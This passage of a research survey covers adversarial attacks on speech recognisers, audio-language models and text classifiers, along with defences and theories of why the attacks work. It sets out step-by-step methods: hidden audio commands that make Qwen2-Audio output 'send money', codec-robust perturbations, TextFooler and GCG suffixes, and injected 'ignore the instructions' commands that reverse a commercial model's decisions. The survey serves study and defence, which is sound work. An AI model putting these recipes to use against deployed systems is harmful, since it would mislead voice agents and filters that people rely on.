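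### Whisper and other newer recognisers

Whisper, a family of open speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, writes text one piece at a time until it produces a marker that ends the transcript. An attacker can make this marker come first, leaving the transcript empty, by playing one short sound before any speech. Raina and colleagues proposed this attack in 2024, and Wong and Shen (2025) tested it on two small English versions of Whisper in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*. They had full access to the models' parameters and trained the sound on recordings of TED talks.

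Wong and Shen added a 0.64-second sound, made for each model, before the speech in recorded talks. It left the transcript empty for 94.8% of talks on one model and 80.4% on the other. The sound's amplitude never exceeded 0.5% of the maximum a recording can hold, a quarter of the amplitude Raina and colleagues had recommended. Wong and Shen did not test whether people could hear it, and because it comes before the speech, no louder sound masks it. The sound made for one model never left the other's transcript empty, even though the two models differ mainly in size.

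Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, generate new speech instead of editing the original waveform. Their attack uses an open network to represent the speech as a list of features, such as which speech sounds are present. It alters those features by up to 10% of their overall size, then uses a second network to turn them back into speech. The aim is to cause any wrong transcript rather than a chosen one. The table gives the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) on English audiobooks.

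| Attack | Whisper-small, no defence | With adversarial training (four versions) | With high frequencies filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Silencing sound | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Strongest earlier gradient attack | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% | 68.4% |

The silencing sound is the strongest attack on the undefended model but is nearly useless against every defence in the table. The feature attack shows the opposite pattern, and it also transfers to other models. Audio made on Whisper-small, without access to the target, raised the error rate to 53% on the large version of Whisper and to about 40% on two recognisers with different designs. However, the adversarially trained models had learned to resist small changes to the waveform, and the feature attack doesn't directly limit the size of those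 changes. Its success mainly shows that the defences don't cover a different kind of change, rather than that they fail at what they were built for.

Someone attacking live speech cannot compute a perturbation for words that the speaker has not yet said. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) address this by transcribing the first few seconds and having a language model predict what comes next. A network trained with access to the target's parameters then uses the prediction to generate a three-second perturbation. On Wav2Vec 2.0, another open recogniser, this raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, roughly three times the result of the best earlier attack on live speech.

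That was the best result among several timings. The attack takes about 0.6 seconds to compute, but the researchers also tested it with no delay. Without the delay, it beat a PGD attack that could use the whole recording in advance. The PGD attack was therefore probably weak, and 35.6% is a poor guide to how much an attack could degrade Wav2Vec 2.0 at this noise level.

### Models that listen and reply

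Audio-language models take in sound and answer in text, so a command hidden in sound could make an assistant act. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model, using its parameters in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). They made two- and four-second bursts of noise that the model would transcribe as "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by an instruction to delete calendar events or send money. When they fed the audio files directly to the model, every burst worked every time, even when the noise values were limited to 1% of the maximum.

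For the test through the air, the researchers raised the limit to 10%, played the noise on a laptop and recorded it with an iPhone. The success rate was zero until they randomly removed bands of frequencies during the search for the noise. It then rose to 70%, and to 100% when they also added random background noise. These percentages come from ten answers that the model generated with different random settings, so they don't measure how well the attack would work in ten different rooms. The noise plays on its own, with no speech to mask it. Even if the model writes "send money", a real assistant might not send it, because the researchers acknowledge that it may have a separate wake-word detector and ask for a password.

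They also tried to make the model mistranscribe ordinary speech. Random noise limited to 1% of the maximum changed an average of 21% of the words in the transcript, and optimised noise changed 28%. When the limit was 10%, random noise still changed 21% of the words, but optimised noise changed 55%. At the lower limit, optimised noise therefore did little more damage than random noise of similar strength, which is some evidence for the reliability claim.

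Compression seemed to be a good defence. After Sadasivan and colleagues compressed the recorded noise with EnCodec, a neural network that shrinks audio files, the attack never worked. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, defeated this kind of defence by making the perturbation inside EnCodec:

1. Convert a recording into EnCodec's internal numbers and add a limited perturbation to them.
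2. Convert the result back to sound and compress it with Opus, a format common in internet calls, at a randomly chosen quality.
3. Give it to the audio-language model and compute the loss for the attacker's chosen reply.
4. Adjust the perturbation, treating the compression as if it had changed nothing when computing the gradient, and repeat.

Compression keeps the parts of a sound that matter most to listeners, and this method puts the perturbation in those parts. About 88% of the perturbation's energy was below 4,000 Hz. Across three models, the reply contained the attacker's text 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate quality. An attack on the waveform, trained on the same compression and adding a similar amount of noise, never succeeded more than 26% of the time. This method also survived MP3 compression up to 100% of the time and AAC compression up to 84% of the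 time, though it was trained on neither.

The attacks' goals included getting a bank's voice agent to confirm a transfer and a screening agent to recommend a job candidate. The researchers set up these situations themselves, had access to the models' parameters, and sent the audio as files rather than playing it aloud. The limit on EnCodec's internal values does not correspond directly to a limit on loudness.

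### Commercial services and voice identification

All the attacks above ran on models the researchers operated themselves. Evidence from commercial services is thinner and conflicting. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tried six published techniques on systems including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found them more resistant than earlier papers had suggested. White-box attacks did not transfer to these systems, and attacks played through the air were especially difficult against the newest versions. Querying the services didn't help much, because estimating the gradient accurately takes 1,000 queries or more and the services return only a final answer.

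A transfer attack published the next year did far better. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports audio that worked for all ten chosen commands on speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, without querying them, and for all ten on devices running Siri and Alexa. The average signal-to-noise ratios were 21.9 dB for the online services and 15.8 dB for the devices, so the perturbations had about 8% and 16% of the original amplitude. This is the best support for the attack claim in speech, though ten commands is a small test and the count doesn't show how reliably each one works. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several other attacks on commercial systems, including one on an assistant's wake-word detector. Companies update these services often,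 so both the failures and the successes may not hold for current versions.

Some systems also check who is speaking by scoring how similar a voice is to a stored sample and accepting it if the score passes a threshold. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) describes an attacker who talks normally while a loudspeaker plays a prepared perturbation that pushes the score over the threshold. Because the attacker's own voice is live, the attack can more easily pass checks that detect recordings, and the same perturbation can work for many sentences. But the perturbation has to suit both the verification model and the room, whose echo the researchers measured with a sweep of tones. A cloned voice doesn't have to be fitted to the model or the room. As Wang and colleagues point out, it requires samples of the victim's speech but no knowledge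 of the verification system.

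## Written text

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An attacker can compute the gradient for those numbers, as for pixels, but can't adjust them slightly. A pixel value can change from 100 to 101, but there is no word a tiny step away from "good". The smallest possible edit changes one character, and a reader can usually see it. Text also has no equivalent of the louder sounds that can mask a change to a recording.

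An attacker can still use the gradient to choose which edits to try. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces this idea to HotFlip, an early white-box attack. If e_a is the embedding of the current token and e_b is the embedding of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly (e_b − e_a) · ∇L. One gradient computation is therefore enough to score every token in the vocabulary, and the attacker tries the most promising ones. The estimate is rough because the distance between two tokens' embeddings is not small.

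The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, but replacing half the words in a review with synonyms can leave its verdict unchanged. Attackers therefore limit the number of words they change, or require the new text to be similar in meaning to the old. Neither limit guarantees that the original label is still correct.

### Swapping words for synonyms

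TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters. Suppose a classifier labels the review "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful" as positive, with a probability of 0.96. (The review and its probabilities are invented.) The attack then works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of "positive" falls. Without "ending" it is 0.90, so that word scores 0.06. Without "wonderful" it is 0.41, and the label flips. In that case the score also includes the rise in the probability of "negative", from 0.04 to 0.59, which gives 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.
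2. Skip common words such as "the", and start with the highest-scoring word, "wonderful".
3. List up to 50 words with similar embeddings, and drop any that are a different part of speech. "Marvellous" and "wondrous" stay, but "wonderfully" goes.
4. Put each candidate into the review, and drop it if a separate model rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
5. If any candidate flips the label, use the one closest in meaning and stop. Here none does, so keep the one that lowers the probability most, "wondrous", at 0.68.
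6. Move on to the next word, "ending". "Finale" gives 0.61, but "outcome" gives 0.44, which flips the label.

The review now reads "A slow start, but the outcome is wondrous". It is stilted, but a reader would still take it as praise.

Jin and colleagues tested the attack on versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 1,000 texts for each task:

| Task | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
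|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news detection | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

The attack depended on choosing the right words. When the researchers replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy on the film review sentences fell only to 68.3%. The fake news result combines two tasks. Making real articles look fake to the classifier was easy, but making fake articles look real, which is what a propagandist would want, was much harder.

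An attacker who cannot query the target would do far worse. When IMDB reviews fooled one of three models, each of the other two still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. The attack on BERT, which did query its target, took an average of 166 queries for a film review sentence and 4,403 for an article in the fake news test.

Synonym lists also don't account for context. In one sentence, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", so a man "testify the ransom money" to another. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 film review sentences before and after an attack on an older network, and the labels matched 92% of the time. But only two people judged each set of texts, which is too few to settle whether such attacks preserve meaning.

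### Misspellings and invisible characters

Other attacks change characters instead of whole words. They may swap two letters, replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, or insert zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Tran (2026) describes a tool in *perturber* that makes 68 kinds of edit, including these. A person still reads the same word, but the classifier receives different tokens, often rare ones.

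Zero-width characters are the closest equivalent in text to faint pixel noise in images, but they are much easier to remove. A program can delete them and convert look-alike letters to ordinary ones before the classifier runs, and a spelling checker can repair many misspellings.

Some harmless edits happen without an attacker, so they matter for reliability. Tran gives examples of a typo or a doubled space causing a language model to change a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one, but these examples don't show how often such errors occur. In a broader test, swapping commonly confused words changed about fifty answers on each model but had almost no effect on overall accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Average accuracy can therefore hide a lot of instability in individual answers. Tran also cites Romanou and colleagues, who found in 2026 that edits of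 this sort could lower accuracy by up to 12%.

### Whether people still agree with the label

The best evidence on how people read attacked text comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 adults. The researchers ran nine word-based attacks, including TextFooler, on classifiers that judge whether film and Yelp reviews are positive or negative. The classifiers used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The researchers then selected over 3,000 altered and unaltered texts of at most 50 words.

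Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, and never saw two versions of the same text in this part. They labelled each text positive or negative and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and a different label to the other 28.14%. But they also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, perhaps because some reviews are ambiguous. The attacks account only for the difference, about 17 percentage points, which is still roughly one in five of the texts that people would otherwise have labelled correctly.

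The average also hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacked texts | 71.86% | 60.33% |
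| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so BAE and CLARE had nearly erased the sentiment of the reviews. Both use a language model that fills in blanks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) explains that CLARE hides part of a text and has the model replace, insert or merge words there. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit in "the ending is ___". If the model replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", the correct label changes, so a classifier that answers "negative" is right and the text is not an adversarial example.

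For the four attacks at the bottom of the table, including TextFooler, the share of original labels was not significantly lower than for unaltered texts. The objection that attacks change a text's meaning is therefore much stronger against some methods than others.

Almost all the attacks made the text look odd. Participants judged 60.33% of altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of unaltered ones. In the altered texts they flagged, they picked out 45% of the changed words. They rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones.

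Ordinary readers would probably be less suspicious than the participants in this test. The questionnaire included an explanation of computer-altered text, and half the texts in this part had been altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues also spread the texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words (20% for FGA and IGA), so heavy edits may have been more common than in a real attack. Heavier edits made people more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label.

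Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that it matters whether readers find a text suspicious, because phishing emails and fake news have to persuade a person after they get past a filter. This limits the claim that adversarial text works as an attack, but it matters less for the claim that adversarial examples exist, which requires only that the correct label stay the same.

### Strings of odd tokens

Some attacks leave the original text alone and add a short string to it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used such attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* to test whether larger language models are harder to fool. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer, then trained them on 20,000 examples for each of six tasks:

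- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
- which of two conversations with an AI assistant is more helpful;
- which of two such conversations is more harmless;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

They tested ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested versions of the more capable Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but only on the first four tasks.

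Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), has full access to the parameters:

1. Add ten arbitrary tokens to the end of the text.
2. Use the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each of them.
3. Try 128 single-token swaps from those lists and keep the best.
4. Repeat from the second step.

Another attack, BEAST, uses no gradients. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, choosing from tokens to which a small language model gives a high probability.

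Adding these strings tests whether a classifier ignores irrelevant material, whereas substituting synonyms tests whether it recognises the same meaning in other words. Added strings also give the attacker far more options. A review in which ten words have eight synonyms each has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions, while Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. But the added text is usually conspicuous. In one printed example, an automatic message about a failed schedule download ends with unrelated words including "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "bijection".

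Adding nonsense to an email does not turn it into spam, so this kind of attack is usually less likely than a synonym attack to change the correct label. In the password and word-length tasks, the correct label cannot change, because the instructions tell the classifier to ignore anything after the second item. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. But in one printed example, BEAST's string adds an insult to the end of the conversation labelled as more harmless, which could reasonably change the correct answer.

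### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Howe and colleagues found that increasing a model's size alone did not consistently make it harder to fool. In film review classification, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in the word length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

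Accuracy on unmodified text would not have predicted these results. The smallest Pythia model labelled at least 98% of emails correctly, and the largest at least 99%. Accuracy on the helpfulness task was much lower, at about 61% to 71%, so many of those answers may have been easy to overturn. The researchers ran GCG for ten rounds on some tasks and two on others, so the success rates are not comparable between tasks.

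Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation. After training against adversarial strings at the end of an email, the larger models resisted most strings inserted 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

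For each model size, the researchers then plotted the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time on spam against the computation the defender uses for adversarial training. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was less than 1 for every size. This means that if the defender doubles their computation, the attacker can keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. With a slope of one half, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

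Attacks on larger models took more computation at the same level of defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. That depends on the trend continuing beyond the models they tested. The comparison also leaves out that a company pays for training once, while someone using GCG must run a new search for each email, so an attack can become too expensive for a spammer even while the slope favours the attacker.

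### Current language models as classifiers

Many services now use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B this way, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier attack that used fixed instructions, such as adding typos or substituting synonyms, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The researchers then let language models design the changes:

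1. One model explains why the classifier gave its answer.
2. Another uses the explanation to write instructions for changing the text.
3. A third rewrites the text.
4. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original.
5. If the classifier is still right or the text has changed too much, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds.

Rewriting texts to make GPT-4o misclassify them succeeded 47% and 52% of the time on two spam collections, 65% on fake news, 75% on toxic comments and 97% on hate speech. It cost about seven cents per text. A filter that looks for improbable wording missed at least 95% of the successful rewrites because they read like ordinary prose.

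These rates probably overstate the weakness, because a language model, not a person, judged whether the rewrites kept their original meaning. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites of hateful and toxic messages were often less aggressive. If a rewrite is no longer hateful, the classifier is right to let it through, so the 97% figure is the least trustworthy. The spam rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer could put the real details back, but the researchers did not test whether the classifier would then catch the message.

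Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem more carefully in *JevAdvBench*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision, such as a probability or one of several options, instead of text. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and used language models to remove edits that changed the right answer, which made up 28% of all candidate edits. This check lowered the measured success rate of one attack, which adds wrong options that closely resemble the right one, from 38.4% to 8.3%.

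| Change | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Options in a different order | 2.4% |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Character edits | 24.1% |
| Someone else's opinion added | 57.5% |
| Flawed argument added | 77.2% |
| Command to ignore the instructions | 92.0% |

When the researchers sent unaltered questions again, Jev's answers were wrong only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of these reversals. Most of the reference answers came from Jev, but three language-model agents that had not seen them agreed with nearly 99% of them.

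Jev resisted synonyms far better than BERT did in 2019, even though the attacker could query it up to 256 times per question. The tasks and checks differ, so this comparison does not directly measure progress, but the failure of older edits on GPT-4o also suggests that models have improved. When Hu and colleagues tried the same edited texts on eight open models, synonyms reversed 3% to 10% of correct decisions. Current language models seem much less sensitive to small wording changes than earlier ones, although image attacks still work on new models.

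The changes that still work well are large and visible. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and the correct topic is "limit". Adding an argument that the answer must be the account balance made Jev choose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. A careful person would reject the argument, so the correct answer is still "limit", but the result is better evidence that bad arguments can mislead the model than that tiny changes can.

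Confidence scores gave only partial protection. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on decisions only if Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. Across all the attacks, the service sent 41.3% of decisions to a person, and 23.5% of the decisions it acted on were wrong.

### Guarantees against word substitution

Because words are discrete, a defender can at least list the edits they want to withstand. The defender gives each word a set of permitted synonyms, and the attacker can choose any combination. The classifier is certified on a text if a proof shows that no combination changes its output. All but the shortest texts have too many combinations to check one at a time, so the proof has to cover many at once.

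Interval bound propagation can certify that replacing words with synonyms won't change a classifier's answer. For each word, the program finds a range of numbers that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, then calculates how much the network's scores could vary within those ranges. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, the answer cannot change. The ranges also include many points that match no real word, so the method often fails to certify texts that are safe.

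Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) use a different bound in *S-GBT*. If δ is the change in the embeddings, then output i of the network can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where M limits how steeply the output can change and T limits how quickly that steepness can itself change. Training keeps both small. The second term matters when an attacker replaces several words whose effects reinforce each other.

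Bouri and colleagues tested their method against three particular attacks, so their results are not proofs of robustness, although they call them "certified robust accuracy". On questions from Yahoo! Answers, a small network trained with the method labelled 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. Under one attack, it kept 90.7% of its correct labels, so it was right on about 57% of all questions.

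Large language models are too big for most such calculations, but randomised smoothing also works on text. Instead of adding noise to each copy, the program keeps s of the text's n words and hides the rest, then takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the winner is safe if its lead is more than 2Δ. Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy keeps four. Changing two words gives Δ = 0.37, and changing three gives 0.51. If the winning label gets 95% of the vote and the other gets 5%, the lead of 0.90 is enough to guarantee the answer against two changed words but not three. If each copy kept ten or more words, even a unanimous vote would guarantee nothing.

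Because a text with most of its words missing is hard to classify, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps with synonyms and counts votes only from the largest group of copies with similar meanings. But each synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a word the attacker has changed can influence the vote even after it is replaced. The paper's bound multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the synonyms preserve meaning, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the value used for that factor.

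A guarantee that limits only the number of changed words also allows changes in meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" can make a positive review negative, but a classifier certified against any one-word replacement must still call it positive. Limiting replacements to a fixed list of synonyms avoids that mistake, but Bouri and colleagues point out that a defender rarely knows which list an attacker will use. Both kinds of guarantee cover only replacements, so neither applies to the added strings that fooled Howe and colleagues' classifiers or the added arguments that fooled Jev.

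## Why small changes work, and whether people share the weakness

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples. These explanations lead to different predictions about which networks should resist attack, whether perturbations should transfer between networks, and whether people should be vulnerable too.

### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. If so, less linear networks should be harder to fool, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these networks are not harder to fool. Some adversarial examples also lie where the linear approximation is inaccurate.

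Other researchers blame the large number of dimensions in the inputs. They have proved that for some mathematical distributions of data, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier could be robust. This can't fully explain the weakness on real photographs, because adversarial training produces networks that resist many attacks.

Ford and colleagues made a related argument in 2019, based on the mistakes networks make under random noise. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph, and the network then errs 1% of the time. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, it lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original photograph, a Euclidean distance of about 0.23. The noise has a length of about 39, so the smallest change that fools the network is about 1/170 as long as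 the noise. On this argument, even a low error rate in noise implies that images the network gets wrong are close to the original. But as Ilyas and colleagues note, the argument doesn't explain why the network makes mistakes in noise.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards any useful feature,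 so it doesn't favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

If attacks work by inserting the non-robust features of the wrong class, a network should be able to learn about real deer from pictures that look like cats. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training image a new target label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as moving each class to the next one on the list. Under that rule, every cat becomes a "deer".
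3. Perturb each image slightly so that the network gives the target label.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target label. To a person, the label now looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with its animal classes merged into nine groups. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images.

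| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from the visible content would label cats as deer and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

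This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. They also trained the same designs in the ordinary way and tested them with attacks computed on the original network. The designs that learned more from the fixed-rule images were easier to fool.

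### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. With random targets, the visible content of an image has no connection to its new label, so a network can learn from even a slight trace of the target class. Goh trained a simple linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably resistant to small changes. After training on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test, so visible features may account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The lower figure of 43.7%, from the fixed-rule images, is therefore the stronger evidence.

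A network can also learn from wrong labels when the images are not perturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network until it was 63.1% accurate, used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace then used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained only on these clothing pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. A model's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, so training on them partly copies the model.

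The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this was close to their own view. They argued that if the attacks had exploited features that were useless on ordinary images, the new network would have learned those features and failed the test.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do fail in this way. The attack aims to fool one network f while ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, keep giving the correct label, so it minimises

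L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

where t is the target label and y the correct one. At a budget of 8/255, it fooled f 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on PGD images scored 23.7% on the ordinary test, while one trained on the new images scored 2.5%. Some adversarial examples therefore contain almost nothing that helps with ordinary images. The contrast also weakens Wallace's objection, because both sets of images had labels that matched the original network's answers, but only one set taught the new network much.

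Memorising wrong labels may be enough to create such flaws. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network was still robust after a single pass through the training data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image.

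Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their point was that fixing the bugs would still leave the attacks that exploit useful features.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated the share of each kind. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then trained four more copies of each network they attacked, from different random starting points, and checked whether the copies also responded to the perturbations. A score of 0 means the copies' answers did not change, and 1 means they changed as much as they do between ordinary images of the two classes. The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, a score low enough to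 suggest a flaw peculiar to the attacked network.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network changed features that its copies also responded to. Flaws specific to one network matter mainly when the budget is too small to alter these shared features. Adversarial training made the shared features much harder to alter, raising the average change needed from about 3/255 to about 13/255.

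Attacks that exploit the individual flaws are also easily undone. Crawford and colleagues designed some attacks to avoid fooling the copies, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images. The network went back to the correct label for about 86% of them, compared with less than 5% for ordinary PGD images. Such attacks would probably be of little use against a camera.

However, a high score on this test doesn't prove that the attack used a useful feature, because copies with the same design and training data could share a flaw that has no predictive value.

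In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They made two sets of CIFAR-10 images, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, and divided it by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. The lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

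Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This conclusion narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim without refuting it, since a shortcut that raises test accuracy is still useful for classification. But it counts against the stronger claim that networks have discovered real structure in the world that people miss.

### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Inside a network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists, and of the whole list as a sum

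h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the image activates it. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. But a typical image activates only a few features, so a network can store many more than d by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

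vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is interference.

Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "panda" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph that activates five of them at strength 1 adds 0.25 to the panda reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker who activates all 200 at strength 0.1 adds 1.0. Many small effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but here they come from the network's features rather than from separate pixels.

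Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. When each input contained fewer active features, the models packed in more features per dimension and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The ordinary model they examined in detail had about twice as much interference as its adversarially trained counterpart. So in these toy models, changing either how densely features were packed or how easy the model was to attack also changed the other.

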